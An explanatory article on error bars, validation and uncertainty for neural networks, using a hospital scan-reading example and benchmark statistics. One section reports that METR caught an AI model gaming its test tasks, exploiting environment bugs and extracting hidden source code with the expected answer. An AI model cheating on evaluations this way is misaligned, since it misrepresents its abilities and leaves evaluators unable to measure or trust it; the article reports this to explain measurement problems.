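# Error bars and validation for neural networks, and what they leave unknown when the network is a black box

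## What are error bars and validation, and what makes a network a black box?

Error bars and validation are the usual ways to judge how far to trust a neural network, the type of computer program behind most current artificial intelligence. An error bar is a stated range or spread around a number, as in a temperature of 20 °C ± 0.5. Validation means checking a finished network against data or conditions that represent its intended use. Scientists and engineers used both long before they had neural networks, and they apply them to networks much as they do to a thermometer or a blood test. But while people can explain how a thermometer arrives at its reading, nobody can explain in any detail how a large neural network arrives at its output, so trust in the network depends more on its error bars and validation.

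Suppose a hospital buys a network that reads medical scans. For each scan, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which its makers say is the probability that the patient has a certain disease. The hospital treats any number above a chosen threshold as a positive. Before relying on the network, the hospital runs it on 2,000 new scans whose diagnoses it already knows. The network gets 100 of the scans wrong, or 5%.

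### Training, testing and the distribution behind them

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers (here, the brightness of each point of the scan), passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and outputs other numbers. In *Machine Learning*, a reference chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe a network as a flexible family of functions f(x; φ), where x is the input and φ is the set of adjustable numbers, called weights and biases (usually just "the weights"). Choosing the weights picks out one function from the family.

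Training searches for good weights using labelled scans, without anyone writing rules about lesions or shadows. A training program feeds the scans through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows with the distance between output and label. It then calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the average loss, moves all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats the process. Each step replaces the weights φ with φ − λ∇R, where R is the average loss over the training scans, ∇R is its slope with respect to each weight, and λ sets the size of the step.

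Testing does not change the network's weights. People run the trained network on a test set, labelled examples kept out of training, and count the errors. They need separate examples because a flexible function can fit its training data very closely and still do badly on other data, which is known as overfitting. Duarte and colleagues add that nobody should use the test set to make decisions about the network, such as when to stop training. Those decisions need a third set of data.

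The hospital cares about the 5% only as a guide to scans outside the 2,000, and for that it needs an assumption about where scans come from. Statisticians imagine a probability distribution P over all possible pairs of scan and diagnosis, and treat each test case as an independent draw from it. Nobody can write P down for medical scans; people only ever see samples. The true error rate is then an average over P,

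R(f) = E[ℓ(y, f(x))],

where y is the right diagnosis and ℓ is 1 for a wrong reading and 0 for a right one. The test score, 100/2,000, is an estimate of R(f) from a sample. If all 2,000 scans came from one machine during one summer, P describes that machine and that summer. Duarte and colleagues give the homely case of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs on well-lit studio photographs and then meets pictures taken in poor light through a scratched lens. Its error rate changes. The general name for such a difference between the inputs of the test and the inputs in use is distribution shift.

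### Two numbers that can carry an error bar

The 5% score can have an error bar, a range that probably contains the true error rate. A single output can have one too. For example, a network that measures the width of a tumour might output 14 mm ± 2 mm. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the uncertainty is usually given as a probability, such as an 80% chance that the scan shows disease.

Error bars and validation measure different things. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case and has little use for the average. The two can differ widely. Suppose 1,800 of the hospital's scans were sharp and 200 blurred, and the network misread 20 of the sharp ones and 80 of the blurred ones. The overall error rate is still 5%, but the rate is 1.1% for sharp scans and 40% for blurred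 ones.

The two also differ in how people can check them. A biopsy result shows whether a prediction about a single patient was right. People can't observe the true error rate directly and can only estimate it from more samples. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, make a related distinction between uncertainty about future observations and uncertainty about inferred quantities, and they give the same reason for concentrating on the first.

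Duarte and colleagues note that a classifier's probabilities depend on how common each class was in the training data. Even a good network's output of 80% therefore needs careful interpretation. If half the training scans showed disease, an output of 80% means that the image raises the odds of disease from 1:1 to 4:1. If only one patient in a hundred is ill, the same image raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%.

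### Two ways of dividing uncertainty

Physicists divide uncertainty into statistical and systematic. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, uses the traditional definition: statistical uncertainty comes from sources of error with a known probability distribution, and all other uncertainty is systematic. Variation from the random choice of scans is statistical. Another 2,000 scans from the same source might have produced 91 errors, or 112, and probability theory describes how such counts scatter. But if the doctor who supplied the "right" diagnoses regularly overlooks one sort of small tumour, the error is systematic, and the count of 100 is off by an unknown amount. Testing on another 20,000 scans labelled by the same doctor would narrow the error bar without correcting this error.

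Machine-learning researchers more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty about an output comes from noise in the data, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two examples. Before a coin toss, even the best possible model gives heads and tails a 50% chance each. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary.

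For a single prediction there is a formula that separates the two, which Haußmann and colleagues state as the law of total variance. One considers all the settings of the weights that remain plausible after training:

total variance = average over settings of (spread of outcomes within a setting) + variance across settings of (predicted average).

The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the spread within one setting is p(1 − p). If two equally plausible settings both give the scan 80%, the total spread is 0.16, all of it aleatoric. If one setting gives 100% and the other 60%, the average is still 80% and the total is still 0.16, but 0.12 is aleatoric and 0.04 is epistemic. A doctor who sees only "80%" cannot tell these cases apart.

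Which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what we choose to measure. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a die roll, which is pure chance until somebody measures all the physical quantities that govern it. Similarly, a blood test may resolve the ambiguity of a scan that fits both a sick and a healthy patient. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and call the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty a modelling convention. Haußmann and colleagues would make an exception for quantum randomness, such as radioactive decay, which in standard theory no further measurement can remove.

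With Scorzato's definition of statistical and systematic errors, the scan example can include both kinds of error under both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so the two distinctions are different. Hüllermeier and Waegeman equate them in passing, giving "statistical" as another word for aleatoric and "systematic" for epistemic.

| Source of doubt | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
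| Which 2,000 scans the hospital happened to draw | Statistical | Epistemic: more scans would pin down the error rate |
| Scanner noise whose distribution the maker has measured | Statistical | Aleatoric |
| Scanner noise whose distribution nobody knows | Systematic | Aleatoric, mixed with ignorance about the noise |
| A doctor who mislabels one sort of tumour | Systematic | Epistemic: a different source of labels would expose it |

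The uncertainty in the first row is epistemic even though sampling is random, because it concerns a fixed quantity, the true error rate, and shrinks as the sample grows. Haußmann and colleagues class the error bar on an estimated rate as statistical and epistemic for this reason. Papers differ on how statistical and systematic errors correspond to aleatoric and epistemic ones. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), a comparison of methods for physicists, treats epistemic errors as always systematic and statistical errors as always aleatoric, which rules out the first row. Haußmann and colleagues leave the second row's combination empty, because they define statistical uncertainty as whatever decreases with more data, and noise in an individual scan does not decrease.

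The last row seems contradictory, since more data is supposed to reduce epistemic uncertainty but not systematic uncertainty. Duarte and colleagues explain that the two communities mean different things by "more data". Physicists mean running the same experiment for longer, while specialists in risk assessment mean collecting a different type of data. The hospital can cheaply collect more of the same data, but that will not help with the mislabelled tumours.

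### What "validation" means

In machine learning, the "validation set" is normally the third set of data mentioned above, used to tune a network that is still under development. In medicine, validating a product means testing it once it is finished. *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 201 papers on networks that diagnose from medical images. "Validation" meant only tuning in 118 of them, only testing in 74, and both in 9. The ambiguity matters because performance during tuning tends to be higher than performance on patients from elsewhere, and 68 of the 201 papers had no held-out test data.

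For a hospital, the regulator's sense of validation is the one that matters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale, and its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers devices that contain such models. According to a summary by WCG, a clinical-research company, the guidance defines validation as confirmation by objective evidence that a product can consistently fulfil the requirements of "a specific intended use".

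So a network can only be validated for particular conditions of use. Evidence from adults on one maker's scanner supports using the network for adults on that scanner, but offers little support for using it on children. Kim and colleagues distinguish internal testing, on a portion split off from the original collection, from external testing, on completely independent data. They consider internal testing most likely insufficient because patients, equipment and habits of practice vary between hospitals. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, a review of machine learning on cancer images, sets a stricter standard for external validation, which also requires a real difference in conditions, such as another scanner manufacturer, protocol, patient population or health system.

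### Readable weights and an opaque network

The hospital's test didn't depend on what was inside the network. Physicists estimate how often a classifier accepts the right particles in the same way, and Duarte and colleagues remark that these procedures apply equally to a classifier built by machine learning, because they already treat the classifier as a black box. A black box in this sense is a system that people study only by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. The term describes how people study the system, so the system itself may be simple. For example, someone could test a three-line formula for heart risk this way without reading it.

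Opacity concerns what people understand. A radiologist can read a formula that adds up a patient's age, the width of a shadow on the scan and its distance from the lung wall, each multiplied by a fixed number. She can see what each number does and object that the formula gives age too much importance. Anyone with the file can read a network's weights too. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that the network is fully transparent in the mathematical sense, since every weight is available and a computer can carry out every step. But the weights have no names, and *Deep Learning* (2018) contrasts the labels an ordinary programmer works with, such as "last_character_typed", with the values inside a network, which are identified only by their node, layer and module.

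Duede uses a scheme from the philosopher Kathleen Creel to specify what is missing. A program is algorithmically transparent if people can establish which high-level rules turn its inputs into outputs, and structurally transparent if they can see how its parts carry out those rules. A trained network is normally neither, because its rules formed during training and no person ever stated them. Part of the difficulty is the number of weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that people can inspect the weights but not survey them. The intermediate quantities that a network computes are also a difficulty. A radiologist who designs a measurement knows why it is relevant, but the network's quantities may, according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), correspond to aspects of the world that people are not used to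 and perhaps cannot interpret.

The training procedure, by contrast, is well known, and students write their own versions of it in a first course. But someone can know each step of the procedure without understanding how the weights change during training, and *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats that gap as a separate kind of opacity.

A network can therefore be opaque without being a black box. Someone who has the weights can study them with white-box methods and may come to understand part of what the network computes. A hospital that has bought only access to the network cannot do this. Philosophers disagree about whether it needs to, or whether a good enough track record makes up for opacity.

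The hospital in the example has an opaque network, has treated it as a black box, and knows that it made 100 errors on 2,000 test scans. A doctor there is looking at a new scan, for which the network's output is 80%. A second hospital, with different machines and patients, wants to buy the network because of its 5% error rate. A regulator wants to know how the network behaves in general, including on scans unlike any in the test. What can each of them justifiably conclude from the test?

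## How sure can a test score be?

The hospital can use the test it has already run to work out how much the 5% error rate depends on which 2,000 scans it happened to draw.

### From 100 errors to an interval

If the true error rate is p, a single result (1 for a misread scan, 0 for a correct one) has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a score on n scans and the true rate. The hospital doesn't know p, so it uses the measured 5% instead:

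standard error = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.49 percentage points.

According to the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve with 95% of cases within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore 5% ± 1.96 × 0.49 points, or about 4.0% to 6.0%. Halving its width would take four times as many scans.

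The 95% describes the method. If many hospitals each tested the network on their own 2,000 scans from this source, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true error rate. Statisticians call this share the coverage. A hospital cannot tell from its own scans whether its interval is one of the 5% that don't contain the true rate.

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives a more cautious interval. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that their average lies more than ε from the true mean is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% with n = 2,000 gives ε ≈ 3.0 percentage points, and an interval of about 2.0% to 8.0%. This is about three times as wide as the normal interval because the inequality holds for any sample size and any error rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most. The normal interval uses the low variance in the data, but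 it needs a sample large enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation. A sample of 2,000 scans with 100 errors is large enough, so the hospital can use the narrower interval. Both intervals require independent scans from the population the hospital cares about, and both apply only to this exact set of weights, so a retrained network would need its own test.

### Ten scans from each patient

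Suppose the 2,000 scans came from only 200 patients, ten from each. A patient with unusual anatomy may cause several errors at once, so the ten results are not independent. If the correlation between two results from the same patient is ρ = 0.3, survey statisticians would multiply the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7,

where m is the number of scans per patient. The standard error grows by √3.7, to 0.94 points, and the interval becomes about 3.2% to 6.8%. The 2,000 scans are worth about 540 independent ones. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't avoid the problem, because it also needs independence. Applied to the 200 patients' averages, it gives an interval from 0% to almost 15%.

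The same problem affects tests of language models, the networks behind chatbots. Developers usually test them on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks, and many benchmarks include several questions about one text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for these. It doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

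Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get questions about the same passage all right or all wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

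The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small language model on school mathematics problems, many of them variants of the same template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The simple 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates from the test data, which serves the same purpose as the clustered formula, raised coverage only to 85%.

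In Qiu's extreme case, all 40 tasks in a test came from a single project in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Resampling whole projects produced intervals that never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. When Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other data and widened the intervals accordingly, they contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the mathematics problems and 94% to 95% of the time on the programming tasks.

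If all the hospital's scans came from one machine, the hospital cannot tell from them how much error rates vary between machines. The second hospital has different machines, so it cannot use the 4.0% to 6.0% interval as it stands.

### Repeated answers and paired comparisons

A scan-reading network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same scan. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

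variance of score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n.

Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides the variance within questions by K. In Miller's illustration, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions happened to be in the test.

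Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls it. In a true-or-false version of his example, a temperature of zero raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance stays the same and repeating questions can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

Whether the error bar should include the variance between questions depends on what the tester wants to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The network's error rate on the hospital's 2,000 scans is exactly 5%, with no sampling error. The interval of 4.0%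 to 6.0% estimates its error rate on the wider population of similar scans. NIST points out that two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A comparison between two networks can be more precise than either score. Suppose a rival network misreads 80 of the same 2,000 scans, for an error rate of 4%. If the hospital treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference is 1 point, with a standard error of √(0.49² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.66 and an interval from about −0.3 to 2.3 points, so the rival might be no better. But the hospital can also compare the networks scan by scan. Suppose 60 scans were misread by both networks, 40 by the first alone and 20 by the rival alone. The scans on which the networks agree contribute almost nothing to the variance of the difference, so its standard error is only 0.39 points. The interval is then 0.2 to 1.8 points,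 and the rival looks better on the same data. Miller recommends paired comparisons like this whenever two models answer the same questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effects of pairing and repetition across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers can detect only differences of 11 points or more between models that solve about half the problems. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also warns that a common shortcut, running a model several times on the same questions and reporting the spread, leaves out the variance between questions.

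Testers can do the calculation in reverse, before the test, to find out how many questions they need. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where v is the variance of the difference on a single question. Miller's example has v = 1/9 and δ = 3 points, which gives 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The hospital would need about 2,350 scans for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between its two networks, so it was slightly lucky to find one with 2,000.

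### When the benchmark is small

Many benchmarks have far fewer than 1,000 questions, because good questions on specialised subjects are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the central limit theorem, the basis of Miller's intervals, is unreliable for benchmarks this small. In its simplest example, a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) then gives a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't show that the model would get every similar question right. In the paper's simulations, the problem was milder with 100 questions, but intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% still contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

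They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval includes every true rate p for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian alternative treats all true rates as equally likely before the test and updates on the results, which gives nearly the same range in this example. For the hospital's 2,000 scans, the Wilson interval is 4.1% to 6.0%, so the choice of method hardly matters.

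Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions but call its failure on small tests "fairly catastrophic". That seems too strong for 100 independent questions, where the intervals are only about a tenth too narrow. Ignoring shared sources can do far more damage, as Qiu's coverage of 51% with 100 questions shows. But small tests often have shared sources too, and when Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, Miller's clustered intervals were also too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every size they tried.

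In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with 15 to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score. For paired comparisons, however, an older adjustment by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the test results and measures the spread of the averages. Its intervals were almost always too narrow for tests with fewer than 100 items.

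NIST fits a statistical model that assigns a difficulty to each question and an ability to each language model. On data from 22 language models, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions about the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a Bayesian version for tests with several levels of grouping, such as questions within topics within subjects. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

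### Averages, reused tests and leaked questions

Even a correctly calculated interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the average error rate, and an average can hide a group with a much higher rate, as it did with the blurred scans. If 40 of the hospital's 2,000 scans came from an old scanner and the network misread 20 of them, the interval around the overall 5% error rate is still correct, but the error rate for patients on the old scanner is around 50%, with an interval of roughly 35% to 65%.

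The hospital can find this out by scoring each scanner separately, if someone recorded which scanner produced each image. But if it checks 50 groups, on average two or three of the 95% intervals will miss the true rate by chance. It should widen the intervals to allow for the number of groups, or confirm any alarming result on new scans.

Reusing a test set causes a similar selection error. Suppose a company tests 50 networks on the same 2,000 scans. Each network has a true error rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. By luck alone, the best network will have a measured error rate of about 3.9%, with a 95% interval that ends below the true 5%. In practice the effect is smaller, because networks trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

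The best-known check on this used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, although the ranking of the classifiers barely changed. The old test set had 50,000 images, so the sampling error on each score was less than half a point. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to overuse of the old test. This is reassuring about reusing test sets, but the drop was still more than twenty times the error bar, despite a careful attempt to sample from the same population.

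A worse problem arises if test questions leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. If 400 of the hospital's test scans had also been in the training set, and the network had memorised them all, its 100 errors would have come from the other 1,600. Its error rate on new scans would then be 6.25%, which is outside the interval. Language models are especially prone to contamination because they are trained on much of the public internet, where benchmark questions and answers appear. An audit OpenAI released in February 2026 found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, as Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified*.

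The usual remedy for contamination is to keep a benchmark's questions or answers private. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies, notes that this reduces the risk and advises testers to consider that risk when they choose a benchmark. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Private questions are harder for outsiders to check, however, and recent audits suggest that benchmark questions need checking.

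### Wrong answers in the answer key

If 40 of the hospital's 2,000 diagnoses are wrong, the true number of errors could be anywhere from 60 to 140. It is 60 if the network was right on all 40 of those scans but the hospital marked it wrong. It is 140 if the network repeated all the mistakes in the labels, which could happen if the same doctor labelled its training data. With 2% of the labels wrong, the error rate on these 2,000 scans could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 7%, a wider range than the sampling interval.

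In well-known benchmarks the share of faulty items can be much higher. A model passes a SWE-bench task if its program passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks, out of 500, that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every task correctly could therefore score as low as 84%. By comparison, the 95% interval for a model that scores 80% on 500 independent tasks is about ±3.5 points. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

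FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written with the help of professional mathematicians, had similar trouble. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the collection, published a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The corrected top tier has 43 problems, down from 50. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and confidence intervals on the old scores would not have revealed the errors.

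Essays and other open-ended answers have no fixed answer key, and testers often have another language model grade them. Such graders have consistent biases, for example towards longer answers. Researchers commonly check that the grader agrees well with people on a sample and then treat its scores as correct. Arawjo's simulations suggest that this is unsafe. On five-point rating scales, for most measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that does not exist was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". One likely reason is that even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when the grader has little random noise.

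Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form the corrected score is

average of the model's grades on all answers + average of (human grade − model's grade) on a random sample.

The second term estimates the grader's bias, and the interval includes the sampling error of that estimate. This turns a systematic error into a sampling error, which statistics can quantify, as long as the sample is random and the human grades are right. The hospital could do the same by asking a panel of specialists to re-diagnose a few hundred of its scans, chosen at random.

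### A scoring rule that outweighs the error bar

In June 2026 METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR reports results as a "time horizon", the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time.

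The model cheated on some of these tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
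|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The interval of 5 to 40 hours is already wide, but both of the other estimates lie outside it. Under the standard rule, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which a competitor, Anthropic, had released a few months before. If the cheating attempts count as successes, the model can do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving the attempts out avoids having to decide how to count them, but it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which explains the enormous middle interval.

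Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. More runs under the same conditions would narrow the intervals without settling how to count these attempts, and METR believes that the amount of cheating also depends on the wording of the instructions. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks.

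## How does a network show doubt about a single output?

The hospital's 5% error rate is an average, so it doesn't measure how much doubt there is about the particular scan for which a doctor sees an output of 80%. Researchers have developed several ways to measure the doubt about a single output, and the one that needs the least extra computation uses numbers the network already produces.

### The softmax score

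The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes it is

p(disease) = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)],

where z₁ and z₂ are the raw scores for disease and for no disease. Scores of 2.4 and 1.0 give 80%. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a common use for such numbers: a "supervisor", a separate component that rejects any output whose uncertainty is above a threshold and hands the case to a person. The hospital could send a radiologist every scan with an output between 20% and 80%. The score doesn't need to be a correct probability for this. It only needs to be closer to 50% on the scans that the network is more likely to get wrong.

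The softmax percentage is often unreliable on unfamiliar scans. Many networks are built from units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Far from the training data, the raw scores of such a network change linearly, so the gap between them usually keeps growing as the input becomes more extreme. If the gap grows from 1.4 to 14, the softmax percentage rises from 80% to more than 99.999%, even though the network had no such scans in its training data. Weiss and Tonella therefore list softmax as fast and simple but misleading.

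A more basic limitation is that a single probability does not show whether thousands of similar training scans support it or none do. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) assigns it an epistemic uncertainty of zero in both cases, because giving a single probability amounts to treating the odds as known exactly.

### A network that outputs a mean and a variance

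For a measurement, such as the width of a tumour, the network can have two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². The usual training loss for one scan with true width y is

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term penalises a wide range, and the second penalises an error that is large relative to the stated range. If the network is wrong by 4 mm, the loss is 2.7 with σ = 2 mm and 1.9 with σ = 4 mm, so the wider range is better. If the network is wrong by only 1 mm, the losses are 0.8 and 1.4, so the narrower range is better. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical size of the error on similar scans, and nobody has to label the scans with a variance.

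Predicting a variance σ² along with the mean adds almost no computation, but it assumes that errors follow a bell curve. It can also interfere with training, because the loss divides each squared error by σ². A scan with a large predicted variance therefore has little influence on the mean, and the network may never learn to measure such scans well. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a reweighted loss that corrects for this.

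Quantile regression trains a model to output the ends of the range directly, such as the widths that 2.5% and 97.5% of similar tumours fall below, so it doesn't need to assume a bell curve. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) found in *CLEAR* that predicting the quantiles of a model's errors gave more sensible ranges than predicting the quantiles of the measurements themselves.

Both methods estimate only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. The network learns to predict the variance just as it learns to predict the mean, so on an unfamiliar scan the variance can be as wrong as the mean.

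### Averaging over plausible weights

Training normally ends with one setting of the weights, even though many others would have fitted the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps all of them and gives each a probability. Someone first chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data. Bayes' rule then turns it into a posterior, the distribution after training:

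posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × probability of the training labels given w.

The prediction for a new scan is the average of the predictions from all settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose there are only two settings, which give the scan probabilities of 90% and 30%, and the training labels are three times as probable under the first. If the prior treats the settings equally, their posterior probabilities are 75% and 25%, and the prediction is 75%. If the prior favours the second setting by three to one, the posterior probabilities are 50% each, and the prediction is 60%.

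With enough data the prior usually stops mattering, because the labels rule out all but a narrow range of settings. A network with more weights than its data can determine is different. Take a toy network that computes a severity score from two features of a scan,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and suppose that in every training scan the two features were equal and the right score was their common value. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits these data perfectly. Now a scan arrives with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Its score is w₁, about which the data contain no information except through the sum. If the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, the posterior for the new score has mean 0.5 and standard deviation s/√2, or about 0.71s. Whoever chose s has chosen the error bar, and a million more training scans of the same kind would not change it.

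Choosing s sensibly is hard. As Weiss and Tonella point out, individual weights in a deep network have little practical meaning, so an expert has no basis for expecting particular values. The network's structure also acts as a kind of prior, because it determines which functions the weights can express.

### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can calculate the average exactly for a network of realistic size, so people use approximations.

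Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, most often an independent bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the centres and widths of these curves to match the posterior as closely as possible. This doubles the number of trainable parameters, and each prediction takes several passes through the network, with new weights drawn each time. The simpler distribution also introduces what Haußmann and colleagues call systematic bias. In the toy network, the data fix w₁ + w₂ near 1, so a high w₁ requires a low w₂. Independent curves can't represent this link, so they can keep the sum near 1 only by making both weights nearly certain. If the training labels contain little noise, variational inference therefore gives the new scan a score of 0.5 with almost no doubt, while the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71s.

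The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. A steep rise means the data determine a weight well, while a slight one means many values are plausible. For a single weight, the method uses a bell curve whose variance is one divided by the curvature of the loss, so a curvature of 100 means a standard deviation of 0.1. The method requires no retraining, but finding the curvature of a whole network takes a lot of computation. Most users apply it only to the last layer and so ignore any doubt about the features that the earlier layers compute.

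Monte Carlo dropout reuses dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step to stop the network from relying too heavily on any of them. If people leave dropout on after training and run the network on the same scan 30 times, they get 30 slightly different outputs, whose spread serves as a measure of doubt. The method requires no extra training, but the spread depends on the dropout rate, which someone may have chosen for other reasons.

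Gillis and Trappenberg identify a weakness in all three methods. If we picture the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, good settings lie in many separate valleys. Each method normally covers only the area around one valley, so it misses the doubt that arises because quite different solutions can fit the same problem.

### Training several networks

A deep ensemble avoids this problem by using several networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, which tend to lead to different valleys of the loss. The networks' outputs are averaged, and their disagreement serves as a measure of doubt. People commonly use five networks, which takes five times the computation of one in both training and use. Gillis and Trappenberg report little benefit from adding more.

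An ensemble can also show the doubt in the toy example. Because the two features were always equal in training, each training step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore keeps its starting value, and networks with different starting weights disagree about the new scan. If the starting weights come from the prior, the networks' predictions have the same spread as the exact posterior.

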